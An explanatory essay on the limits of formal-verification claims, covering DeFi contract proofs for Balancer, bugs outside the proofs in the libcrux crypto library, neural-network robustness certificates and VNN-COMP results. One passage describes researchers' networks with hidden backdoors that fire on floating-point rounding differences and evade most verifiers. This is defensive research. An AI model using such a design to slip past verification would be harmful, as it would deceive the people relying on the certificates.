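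The OpenZeppelin report is the clearest about what its bounds exclude. The other two give the number of iterations without the mode beside it, so readers can't tell from the number alone whether longer executions went unchecked. A specialist could probably find out from the prover's output, which both reports link to, but a depositor is unlikely to try.

The vault proofs in the Jupiter Lend report also assume that every token has nine decimal places. With nine decimals, the functions that scale amounts return them unchanged, so the proofs don't test scaling, the step that went wrong at Balancer. The assumption may be harmless, and the proofs let some prices vary to catch rounding errors. But the assumption is stated on page 29, while the summary on page 4 says that the contracts are correct with respect to the rules. The short descriptions on Certora's website leave out even more. One says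 that the company "audited and formally verified" a library, without giving any bounds.

### "Highly unlikely" in version 3

Certora's post after the attack also reassured users of Balancer's version 3. The company had checked the round-trip property on that version and wrote that this made such exploits "highly unlikely", because the prover covers all possible values even in simple scenarios.

The proof does not establish this probability. Certora says the main version 3 contract was too complex for the prover, so it checked the property on "simplified pool semantics" and added tests where it could not complete a proof. The prover covered every value in the simplified model, but Certora warns in its post that simplification can hide rounding errors. The post also contains no mention of a version 3 proof of the other property, that no operation reduces the value of a pool token. A longer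 sequence may be unsafe even if a swap followed by its reverse is safe, and Trail of Bits warns about edge cases in such sequences.

There are better reasons to expect version 3 to resist this attack. Its designers removed the composable pools, used 18-decimal precision for all pool operations and specified a rounding direction for every calculation. Trail of Bits independently confirmed that the flaw was absent. "Highly unlikely" may therefore be a fair engineering judgement, but users could mistake it for the result of a proof.

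It also covers only exploits of this kind. Certora's *Balancer V3* (2024) reviewed several versions of the code from August and September and reported that the contracts were correct with respect to its rules. That December, Trail of Bits' *Balancer v3* (2024) listed 21 issues, including three ways to drain the main contract, though some may have been in code that changed after Certora's review. Cantina's *Balancer*, a review of a newer type of pool called ReCLAMM, describes a profitable round trip that exploits a shifting price range rather than rounding. The reviewers rated it low risk, and Balancer fixed it.

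A more accurate statement about version 3 would be: "In a simplified model of a pool, we proved that swapping one token for another and back never makes a profit. We reviewed and tested the full contract's calculations but could not prove all of them correct."

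## The libcrux cryptographic library and the edge of the verified code

Cryptographic code is easier to specify than an exchange, because public standards set out exactly what each function must compute. The company Cryspen makes libcrux, a cryptographic library in Rust. An older copy of the library's README called it "the formally verified crypto library". Firefox, OpenSSH and Signal have integrated code from libcrux, according to *High-Assurance Post-Quantum Cryptography* (OpenSSL Conference, 2025).

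In *Verification Theatre* (2026), Nadim Kobeissi of the audit firm Symbolic Software describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, a related library for public-key encryption. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. Kobeissi now calls the libraries' makers CE Labs, the name of a cryptographic engineering spin-off that Cryspen launched in June 2026 (Cryspen, *Announcing CE Labs*, 2026).

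### From Rust code to a proof

Part of libcrux comes from HACL*, an older library by researchers at Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University. They wrote most of its algorithms in F*, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, then proved them correct and compiled them to C. Cryspen converts the result to Rust with a research tool, then writes unverified Rust functions by hand for other programs to call.

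For newer algorithms, Cryspen's programmers write Rust directly and verify it with a tool called hax. The algorithms include ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on a secret key, and ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. Both should withstand attacks by quantum computers. In *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM*, Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that the ML-KEM code never panics (stops with an error) and computes the right result.

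A programmer attaches a contract to a Rust function. According to Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade*, hax then rewrites the Rust compiler's internal version of the program in 35 phases. Each phase removes a language feature, such as loops or mutable variables, until only a mathematical function in F* remains. F* works out what must be true of that function, and a solver tries to prove it. For example, if the Rust code adds two one-byte numbers, F* requires a proof that the sum never exceeds 255.

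The proof therefore covers the F* translation, not the compiled Rust that users run. Developers can also "admit" a module, which makes F* accept its proofs without checking them, even if they are wrong. This is convenient when a proof is unfinished or slow to check.

The newer README for libcrux is worded more carefully than the old heading. It describes three badges: not yet verified, verified through HACL*, and verified with hax. It warns that the functions around HACL* code may be unverified, and that nobody has verified that compiled programs resist side-channel attacks. But the hax badge means "most (or all)" of the default code is verified, so users have to read the notes for each part of the library. For ML-KEM, Cryspen's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024) lists serialization, which converts numbers to bytes and back, among the verified code.

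### Bugs outside the proofs

One of the nine bugs in unverified code caused real decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet, the part of the protocol that keeps replacing message keys. Kobeissi attributes the failures to a difference in byte order between backends, which are versions of the same code for different processors. The number 3,328, for example, consists of the bytes 13 and 0 (13 × 256 + 0), and code that reads them in the opposite order gets 13 (0 × 256 + 13). Two backends that use different byte orders may each still decrypt their own messages, so a test that encrypts and decrypts on one machine can pass.

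In November 2025, Filippo Valsorda reported another platform-specific bug, in which libcrux's ML-DSA code produced different keys and signatures from the same seed on two Arm computers. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) traces the difference to an instruction that speeds up the hash function SHA-3. The substitute code that libcrux used on processors without this instruction passed on the wrong arguments. A proof about code that calls such a function normally assumes that the function works as documented, so it would not reveal the mistake.

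The most serious bug in hpke-rs was in the counter that numbers encrypted messages. The library must never use a number twice under one key, but it stored the number in 32 bits, so the counter returned to zero after 4,294,967,296 messages. The code checked for overflow using a limit that no 32-bit number can reach. Debug builds stopped at the overflow, but the release builds that customers run continued. Repeated numbers expose messages much as in the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi. An application sending 1,000 messages a second under one key would take about 50 days to reach this point, so probably few users were at risk.

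Symbolic Software argues that formal verification is not designed to catch bugs of this kind. That seems wrong for the counter, because hax requires a proof that an addition cannot overflow and would have flagged the line if Cryspen had applied it there.

### A false proof that nobody ran

The remaining four bugs were in specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* describes three of them, all in ML-KEM.

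ML-KEM packs 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, into bytes. One function in libcrux unpacks 24 bytes into 16 such numbers. A lemma (a minor theorem used in a larger proof) stated that each number fits in one bit, and so is 0 or 1. If all 24 bytes are 255, every number is 4,095, so the lemma is false. A developer had apparently copied it from the function that unpacks 1-bit numbers and forgotten to change the 1 to 12. The description of the code change included the words "remove admit".

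F* would normally reject a false lemma, but it did not check this one, for three reasons. The default build admitted every module on a list of slow ones, including this module. The proof script skipped its own work whenever a module was admitted. Symbolic Software found nothing in the repository that ever turned on full checking. Cryspen's verification status table still listed "yes" for the module under lax checking, runtime safety and correctness, although a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax".

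In the second case the specification was wrong and the Rust code was right. To save space, ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits and later decompresses them. Decompressing y means calculating 3,329 × y / 2^d and rounding to the nearest whole number. Programmers do this by adding half the divisor, then dividing and dropping the remainder:

⌊(3,329y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋.

The specification added 1,664 instead of 2^(d−1). The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down, and belongs in the compression formula. For d = 4 and y = 0, the correct answer is 0, but the specification gave ⌊1,664 / 16⌋ = 104.

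Symbolic Software slightly overstates the error by claiming that the two formulas disagree on every input for d = 1, 4, 5, 10 and 11. For d = 11, they disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 inputs, and both give 0 when y = 0. The specification is still wrong, and completing the proof would have exposed the error, because correct code cannot satisfy that specification. But Cryspen's build also admitted, without proof, the module that should have linked the code to the specification.

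The third error was a missing step in the specification of encryption. The fourth, in ML-DSA, was a wrong specification of multiplication. Kobeissi reports that proofs about the version for Intel's AVX2 instructions took this specification as an axiom, which made them unsound.

### The comparison with Amazon

Kobeissi sorts failures at the verification boundary into five types and finds the same types in the verified parts of Amazon's LibCrypto. *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (Dodds, 2022) claims only that the company Galois had verified "key properties" of that library.

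Both projects have all these types of failure, so the comparison depends on how they manage them. Kobeissi looks at three practices: systematic documentation, automatic checking of proofs whenever the code changes, and clear communication of scope. In the case of the false lemma, libcrux did badly on the first two, because three records of the module's status conflicted and no automated process ran the proof. Its badge for "most (or all)" of the code also communicates scope poorly, so the comparison presumably favours Amazon.

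### Cryspen's reply and what came after

Cryspen's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, replied to the first findings on 12 February. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), he argued that verified libraries still have bugs, mostly in the unverified code around the proofs, and that the benefit of verification is that reviewers can concentrate on that code.

In the HACL* cryptographic library, a small amount of unverified code accounted for many of the known bugs. The library's 245,000 lines of verified F* generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. It also needs 1,800 lines of unverified C, equal to just over 1% of the generated code. In nine years of use, the team twice found bugs in the specifications. Users more commonly found bugs in the unverified C, for example in the handling of byte order on machines that the team did not test.

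Bhargavan replied that libcrux's repositories carefully document which modules and properties Cryspen has proved, and that the company was making its documentation more precise. The reply acknowledged two recent bugs, including the SHA-3 one, for which Bhargavan took the blame. It did not mention hpke-rs. Bhargavan wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. Symbolic Software published the three ML-KEM errors the same day.

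| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Valsorda reports the SHA-3 bug, and Cryspen fixes it |
| 5 February 2026 | Symbolic Software publishes its first findings |
| 12 February | Bhargavan replies; Symbolic Software publishes the ML-KEM errors |
| 17 February | Symbolic Software publishes bugs in ML-DSA |
| 7 March | Symbolic Software adds five bugs, for a total of sixteen |
| 6 April | Kobeissi releases a second paper, about hax |
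| 25 June | Kobeissi revises the first paper, which now covers thirteen vulnerabilities |

Read narrowly, Bhargavan's statement is not contradicted by the ML-KEM errors, because Symbolic Software found them in the specifications and the lemma, not in the Rust code concerned. But readers would take "verified code" to mean code whose proofs somebody had checked. Bhargavan also wrote that every change must "reverify all the code" before Cryspen accepts it, which cannot have been true of modules that the build admitted without verifying them.

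Independent tests suggest that the ML-KEM code is good. In *cross checking post quantum kem part 2*, bshastry reports about 10 million runs that found no differences between libcrux and other implementations. Such tests can show that the code is reliable, but users of a verified library also expect the proofs to exist.

Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) reports five bugs, mostly in neighbouring projects, which accounts for the higher total. One component rejected about three quarters of valid signatures of a common type, which breaks connections but doesn't let an attacker in. Each signature contains two 32-byte numbers, and the standard encoding adds a zero byte to any number whose first bit is 1. The component accepted only numbers of exactly 32 bytes, so it accepted a valid signature only if both first bits were 0, which happens a quarter of the time.

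A bug in Bertie, Cryspen's program for secure web connections, is more worrying. Researchers had worked on proofs about its cryptographic handshake, but the client never checked who had issued a server's certificate or which website it was for. An attacker could therefore use a home-made certificate to pose as any website. Proofs about a handshake often assume that the server's public key is genuine, but nothing in Bertie established that.

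### Advisories and interests

The two companies also disagree about how to warn users. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen fixed the SHA-3 bug without announcing it. An outside developer filed the advisory that entered RustSec, a public database of vulnerabilities in Rust software, in December 2025. Cryspen asked for the advisory to name the internal component at fault instead of the libraries that people use directly. Symbolic Software thought this would hide the problem from users. The worry seems exaggerated, because the standard tool for checking Rust projects against the database also covers indirect dependencies.

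In February, Symbolic Software submitted four fixes as public pull requests. Symbolic Software says Cryspen closed them, blocked its access, called the disclosures "irresponsible" and later applied the fixes without credit. It also complained that Cryspen rated the counter bug only "medium" in severity, and that RustSec still had no advisories for the worst bugs by 7 March. CVE Reports' *The Verification Theater* (2026) gives the hpke-rs advisory, which covers several flaws, a score of 9.8 out of 10.

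Bhargavan's reply asked people to email suspected vulnerabilities and be patient while Cryspen investigates. RustSec's *Create an Advisory* similarly tells outsiders to report a problem to the maintainers first, wait for confirmation and coordinate the disclosure. Symbolic Software published its findings within two days of its first pull request, which gave Cryspen little time. But Cryspen's silence about the SHA-3 bug had left users dependent on a volunteer.

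Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. Symbolic Software sells audits, and in May it released a competitor to Cryspen's hpke-rs. Its *hpke-ng* (2026) promotes the new library with benchmarks against hpke-rs. Cryspen's *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography* announces a partnership with Google and offers some versions of the code under licence. These interests are a reason to discount how each side describes the work, but anyone can check a technical claim such as whether 4,095 fits in one bit.

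### Gaps in the translation

In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) examines hax and identifies three kinds of gap. The translation can change what the code means. F* can accept an operation as an axiom without stating what it computes. Developers can also insert facts that nobody has proved. Kobeissi wrote five small programs to demonstrate these gaps, so these examples are not bugs in libcrux.

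One program prepares a secret key for the signature scheme Ed25519. The standard requires a certain bit of the key to be 0. The program sets it to 1, then uses a hax command to assume that it is 0. F* can prove anything from this contradiction. Kobeissi points out that the signatures still verify, but the wrong bit changes the public key, so comparing it with the examples published in the standard should reveal the error.

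Another program signs messages with ML-DSA. A signer must discard any candidate signature that would reveal something about the secret key, and try again. By default, hax translates this kind of loop in a way that prevents F* from proving anything about its result. If a programmer mistakenly reversed the check, so that the loop kept the signatures it should discard, F* would not detect the error. According to Symbolic Software, an attacker could recover the key from around 1,000 signatures produced without this check, although ordinary tests would catch a reversed one.

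F* fully verified three of the five programs and rejected the other two, including the ML-DSA one. Symbolic Software attributes the rejections to an unrelated limitation of F* and adds that, in practice, projects admit modules with such loops. The demonstrations are therefore better evidence of which properties a hax proof can leave uncovered than of bugs that would escape both proof and testing.

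Bhargavan had partly answered this criticism in advance by listing hax among the things that Cryspen must review and test because no proof covers them, but users could not have learned from this that some loops were effectively unverified. Symbolic Software told hax's maintainers about the loop problem before publication and described the fix as one line. It also accepts that hax provides genuine verification for simple loops and arithmetic.

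### A paper that lists what it trusts

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026), by a team largely from Microsoft, shows how to state such limits at the outset. The team verified 16,700 lines of Rust for SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. AI agents wrote most of the proofs, and Lean checked them. The paper's section on what readers still have to trust comes before any detailed results.

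The list includes the Rust compiler, two translation tools that do the same job as hax, and descriptions of processor instructions that the team transcribed from manufacturers' manuals. The SHA-3 bug in libcrux shows why those descriptions matter. The translation tools start from a later stage of compilation than hax does, and according to Symbolic Software, hax would have to do the same to close two of its gaps. Proofs about the compiled program can remove the compiler from such a list. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved security properties of Signal's machine code and reported that 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust.

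Ho and colleagues also trust that their specifications match the standards, but they give reasons. They keep the specifications close to the standards, line by line, and run them on official test data. Such a test would very probably have exposed the missing step in Cryspen's specification of ML-KEM encryption.

The table shows what someone who uses SymCrypt can find out.

| User's question | Answer from Ho and colleagues |
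|---|---|
| What did they prove? | The code is memory-safe, never panics and computes what the formalised standard requires |
| Which processors does this cover? | 64-bit Intel-compatible and 64-bit Arm |
| What must my own program do? | Call the functions safely and meet their stated conditions |
| Can I use the verified ML-DSA code in a product? | It is experimental, and they do not claim that it is ready |
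| Do I have to read the proofs? | No, only the specifications and the main theorems |
| Could the code leak a key through timing? | They did not prove that it can't |

The programmers wrote the code in a style meant to prevent timing leaks. SymCrypt's developers also look for leaks in the compiled programs by other methods, but Ho and colleagues claim protection through those methods only on Intel-compatible processors. A reader can therefore tell that neither the proofs nor these checks cover timing attacks on an Arm laptop.

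## Robustness certificates for neural networks

Unlike cryptographic code, an image classifier has no complete specification, so researchers usually prove only that small changes to a particular image will not change the label the classifier gives it. They call such a proof a robustness certificate. Developers often summarise thousands of certificates as a single percentage, which is easy to misread.

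### What a certificate covers

Under the usual definition, given in *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), a network is robust at an input x within a radius r if it gives every input within distance r of x the same label as x.

A network receives a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. Verifiers most often measure the distance between two images by the largest difference in any one of these numbers. Within a radius of 2/255, each number can rise or fall by up to two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a change people rarely notice.

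As with the bounds in program checking, the result does not cover inputs beyond the radius. Another photograph of the same cat is normally far outside it, as is the same photograph rotated by a few degrees. The certified label may also be wrong. If the network classifies a dog as a cat, the certificate guarantees only that small changes to the image will not change that label.

### Bounding the network layer by layer

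A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so there are far too many nearby images to test. A verifier instead calculates a range for each neuron that includes every value the neuron could take, then uses those ranges to calculate the ranges in the next layer. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this is sound because the true outputs always lie inside the calculated ranges. If everything in those ranges has the required property, the network has it too.

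Take a network with two inputs, a and b, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)
h₂ = max(0, a − b)

The network answers "cat" if h₁ is larger and "dog" if h₂ is larger. For a = 1 and b = 0.5, h₁ is 1.5 and h₂ is 0.5, so the answer is "cat" with a margin of 1. With a radius of 0.1, a lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6. Then h₁ is at least 1.3 and h₂ is at most 0.7, so the margin is at least 0.6 and the answer is "cat" for every input in these ranges.

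| Radius | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Lowest margin from the ranges | True lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 to 2.1 | 0 to 1.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 to 2.7 | 0 to 1.7 | −1.4 | −0.2 |

At a radius of 0.3 the answer never changes, but the ranges are too loose to prove it. They combine the lowest h₁, which requires a = 0.7, with the highest h₂, which requires a = 1.3, and a cannot have both values at once. The verifier can fix this by splitting the problem into two cases. If a is at least b, the margin is (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b, which is at least 0.4. If a is less than b, h₂ is zero and the margin is a + b, which is at least 0.9. The margin is positive in both cases, so the certificate is valid. At a radius of 0.6 no certificate is possible, because a = 1 and b = −0.1 produce the answer "dog".

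Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could in principle need 2³⁰⁰ of them. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete. They leave some questions undecided, including some where the network is robust.

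### Certified accuracy

A network that labelled every image "cat" would qualify for a certificate on every image at any radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves that all images within a given radius get the same label. The all-cat network would score 10% on CIFAR-10, a standard test set with equal numbers of images in ten classes.

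The table shows four of the networks described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on an annual contest between verifiers. The verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

| Test set and radius | Network | Labelled correctly | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
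| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

The third network has to withstand changes four times as large as the first does, but if the radius is left out, the first appears almost twice as robust. The last network has the lowest score despite having the smallest radius, at least partly because TinyImageNet has 200 classes instead of ten.

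Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. The wide CIFAR-10 network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one at the same radius, but α,β-CROWN left more images undecided for the wide network. If all the undecided images turned out to be robust, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%, so these figures don't show which network is more robust.

The distance measure matters just as much. Some certificates cover changes up to a given Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. On a scale from 0 to 1, a Euclidean radius of 0.5 allows one number to change by half its full range, or all 3,072 to change by about 0.009 each. A certificate that allows each number to change by up to 8/255, or about 0.03, does not cover the first change but allows all the numbers to change by more than in the second, so neither certificate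 implies the other.

Some distances have a physical meaning. In one set of problems from the 2026 competition, an indoor robot's camera moves slightly, and α,β-CROWN proved that the label stayed the same in 93 of 100 cases. Ladner and colleagues give a hundredth of a millimetre as an example of the movements covered. Describing those 93 cases as "verified robust to camera movement" would be literally true but badly mislead anyone building a robot.

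### Certificates with a confidence level

The certificates described so far are deterministic. If the verifier and its assumptions are sound, the certified property holds for every input within the radius. Randomized smoothing produces probabilistic certificates instead and works on much larger networks, because it only requires running the network many times.

The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, asks the network to label each copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the network would label a share p of all possible noisy copies "cat", where p is more than half. A theorem then guarantees that the majority vote stays "cat" for any change with a Euclidean length below

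r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If p is only just above half, r is close to zero. As p approaches 1, r grows.

Nobody knows p exactly, so developers estimate it from a sample, and the radius they can claim depends on the confidence level they choose. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels all of 1,000 noisy copies "cat". If p were below 0.9931, the chance of this result would be less than 0.1%. The developer can therefore claim with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of about 1.23. At 95% confidence, the same 1,000 labels give a radius of about 1.37. A developer who doesn't report the confidence level can therefore lower it and advertise a larger radius without any new evidence.

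The 99.9% confidence level means that the sampling procedure certifies too large a radius at most once in 1,000 times, not that the label has a 99.9% chance of being correct. If a developer tests 10,000 images, up to about ten certificates could be wrong on average. The certificate covers only the majority vote over noisy copies of the image, not a product that runs the network once on the original. A full claim would be: "With 99.9% confidence, the majority vote over noisy copies of this image stays 'cat' for every change of Euclidean length up to 1.23, with noise of standard deviation 0.5."

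Probabilistic results are easily mistaken for proofs when a table lists both. Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, can use conformal prediction, a statistical technique, for networks too large for their exact methods. A third, SobolBox, samples inputs and searches for violations. Its developer describes a "holds" answer as high-confidence but unsound. Yet on one set of 60 problems, the results list 59 properties as "Verified" by SobolBox, exactly as they do for α,β-CROWN. Other tools agreed, so all 59 answers were probably right, but the table doesn't show that SobolBox proved none of them.

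### Rounding errors and the deployed network

Even a deterministic certificate applies to a mathematical function, whereas the computer running the network rounds nearly every result. Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that many verifiers modelled this rounding inaccurately. They found inputs that contradicted one verifier's robustness claims, and constructed networks for which another gave wrong answers.

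Later verifiers accounted more carefully for rounding in their own calculations. Szász and colleagues showed that this is not enough, because the deployed network may round differently. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0, whereas in 64-bit arithmetic it equals 1. The output of a neuron that calculates this sum therefore shows which arithmetic the computer is using.

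Szász and colleagues took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added neurons whose output depends on how the computer rounds. They connected these neurons to a backdoor that makes the network give wrong answers. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Other versions detected the order of additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴ gives 512. Adding 2²⁴ before the ones gives 0, because each added 1 is lost to rounding. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, so the order can vary. One network was 0.11% accurate when a graphics processor handled one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when it handled ten.

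They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. A verifier that accounted for every way of running the network would have certified none of those images.

| Backdoor | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|
| Triggered by a precision other than the verifier's | 10 of 10 |
| Triggered by order of additions, easy to detect | 0 of 10 |
| Triggered by order of additions, harder to detect | 6 of 10 |
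| Triggered by order of additions, hardest to detect | 10 of 10 |

None of the eight tested combinations of software, hardware and batch size triggered the hardest backdoor, so its row shows a possible failure rather than an observed one. The precision row is more worrying, because developers often train and verify a network at one precision and run it at another.

All these networks were built to deceive the verifier. The experiments show that a buyer can't rely on a certificate for a network from an untrusted supplier, but they don't show how often certificates fail for ordinary networks. Rounding usually changes an ordinary network's outputs only slightly, which can invalidate a certificate only if the margin is close to zero.

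Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found counterexamples that violated a property on one kind of hardware but not on another. They scored the contest twice, first accepting only exact violations and then allowing a tolerance of one in a million. Excluding SobolBox, the number of answers marked wrong on the main problems rose from 7 to 58 with the tolerance. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the permitted region. They accepted an output that fell short of violating the property by up to 0.0001, but did not use it to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

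Szász and colleagues find that the existing method works if the computer always performs the same operations in the same order, because the verifier can then follow that order and apply the same precision and rounding. The certificate then covers only one build of the network on one type of machine, and a new graphics processor or software library may invalidate it. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers with a fixed number of decimal or binary places and makes rounding errors easier to bound, but they offer no verifier that solves the problem.

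Proofs that an independent program can check help guard against bugs in the verifier, but they can be very large. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2026) reduced proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, while verification took 7% to 20% longer. A checked proof would still not cover a deployed network that rounds differently from the verified model.

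### ACAS Xu and "verified collision avoidance"

Researchers have tested verifiers for years on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The research version consists of 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons. Each network takes five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice: weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn, strong right turn, and "clear of conflict".

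The standard test has ten properties. Researchers check the first four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. One property requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

In 2026 three verifiers settled every check within about two minutes each. They proved 139 of the checks and found counterexamples to the other 47, so the networks failed a quarter of them. The results list the verifiers as having solved "100.0%", which a hurried reader could take to mean that the networks passed. Not every failure is dangerous, since some properties restrict the scores rather than the advice. The networks also failed all 50 checks in a new set that tested whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic. Monotonic roughly means that an output always moves in the expected direction when an input rises.

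Passing all 186 checks would not prove that aircraft avoid each other. Each property concerns the advice given at one moment, but whether aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advice. A network could advise a left turn, then a right turn a second later, and keep alternating. It would never advise "clear of conflict", so it would satisfy the property described above, but the aircraft would continue roughly straight towards the other one. The properties also assume that the sensors are accurate and do not cover how the other aircraft manoeuvres.

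To prove that no collision occurs, researchers would have to verify the networks together with a model of both aircraft over time. Some tools can do this for simpler systems. Ladner and colleagues give the example of a network that controls a car and must keep it at a safe distance for a set period.

MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a tutorial for engineers, is precise when it describes verifying "properties" of the networks. But it also describes the larger project as "formally verifying a set of neural networks" that prevent collisions, and the project's title begins "Verify and Deploy". The tutorial shows the individual properties, but a manager who reads only the project's title may not realise that none of the properties checked is the absence of collisions. A safer description would be: "We checked ten properties of single advisories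 on 45 research networks. Of 186 checks, 139 passed and 47 failed. We did not analyse whether aircraft that follow the advice avoid each other."

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108 and had no answers marked as wrong. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the problem sets.

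| Problem set | Parameters per network | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet16. Kaulen and colleagues explain that these properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image, so readers can learn little from "verified a network with 138 million parameters" about how much the images could change. Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, remain harder to verify even at a much smaller size. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certificates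 for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, but they concern how its first two layers distribute attention between words, not the text it produces.

The problem sets are also not random samples. To make the contest harder, the organisers of the CIFAR-100 set removed images that a basic method could verify, so 127 out of 200 is not the network's certified accuracy. In the sentence set, each property covers a box of numerical vectors that represent rewordings of a sentence, and a rewording that the researchers did not generate may fall outside it.

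A "proved" result may also be impossible to confirm. The tool ACT reported that all 200 properties of the vision transformers hold, while the next best tool proved only 123. ACT received full marks because the competition's organisers treat such an answer as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT may have a better method for these networks, or it may have a bug. The problem set can't show which, because its designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. To catch such bugs, the competition now includes problems with answers known in advance or with hidden counterexamples.

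### Reporting under ISO/IEC 24029-2

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from August 2023, sets out how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Its overview (ISO/IEC, 2023) lists three possible outcomes: a mathematical proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A company can therefore follow the standard and find that its network is not robust, so the phrase "assessed under ISO/IEC 24029-2" should not reassure a customer who has not seen the results.

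The standard treats formal methods as a complement to statistical testing. The ISO/IEC draft of its next part explains that formal methods can show how a network performs under local variations, while statistical methods can explore a wider range of conditions. Certificates for every image in a test set would not predict accuracy in fog if the set had no foggy images.

The three outcomes are a good basis for reporting certified accuracy. For the wide CIFAR-10 network, a full statement could be: "The network labels 85.37% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. For 60.28%, α,β-CROWN proved that the network keeps the correct label under any change of up to 2/255 in each colour value. It reached no conclusion for 14.33% within 1,000 seconds per image. The remaining 25.39% were mislabelled or had a counterexample. The proofs apply to the network as a mathematical function and do not cover rounding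 on the customer's hardware."

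## Proof claims about what AI systems produce

No verifier can yet prove much about a network as large as the ones behind chatbots. Developers can instead check each output and leave the AI system itself unverified. A proof checker works the same way whether a student or a chatbot wrote the proof, so the size of the AI system doesn't matter. Each result covers only the output checked, not the system's general behavior. Amazon has advertised such checks for chatbots' answers, Lean's chief architect for a compression program, and OpenAI for hundreds of mathematics papers.

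### Amazon's checks on chatbot answers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells Automated Reasoning checks to companies that run chatbots. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks test ordinary text against policies the customer defines. The customer supplies a document, such as a staff handbook, and the software turns it into logical rules. When the chatbot answers a question, the software also translates the conversation into logic, and a solver tests the answer against the rules.

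Suppose a handbook states that full-time employees may take parental leave after twelve months of service. The rule could be

eligible ⇔ full-time ∧ months ≥ 12.

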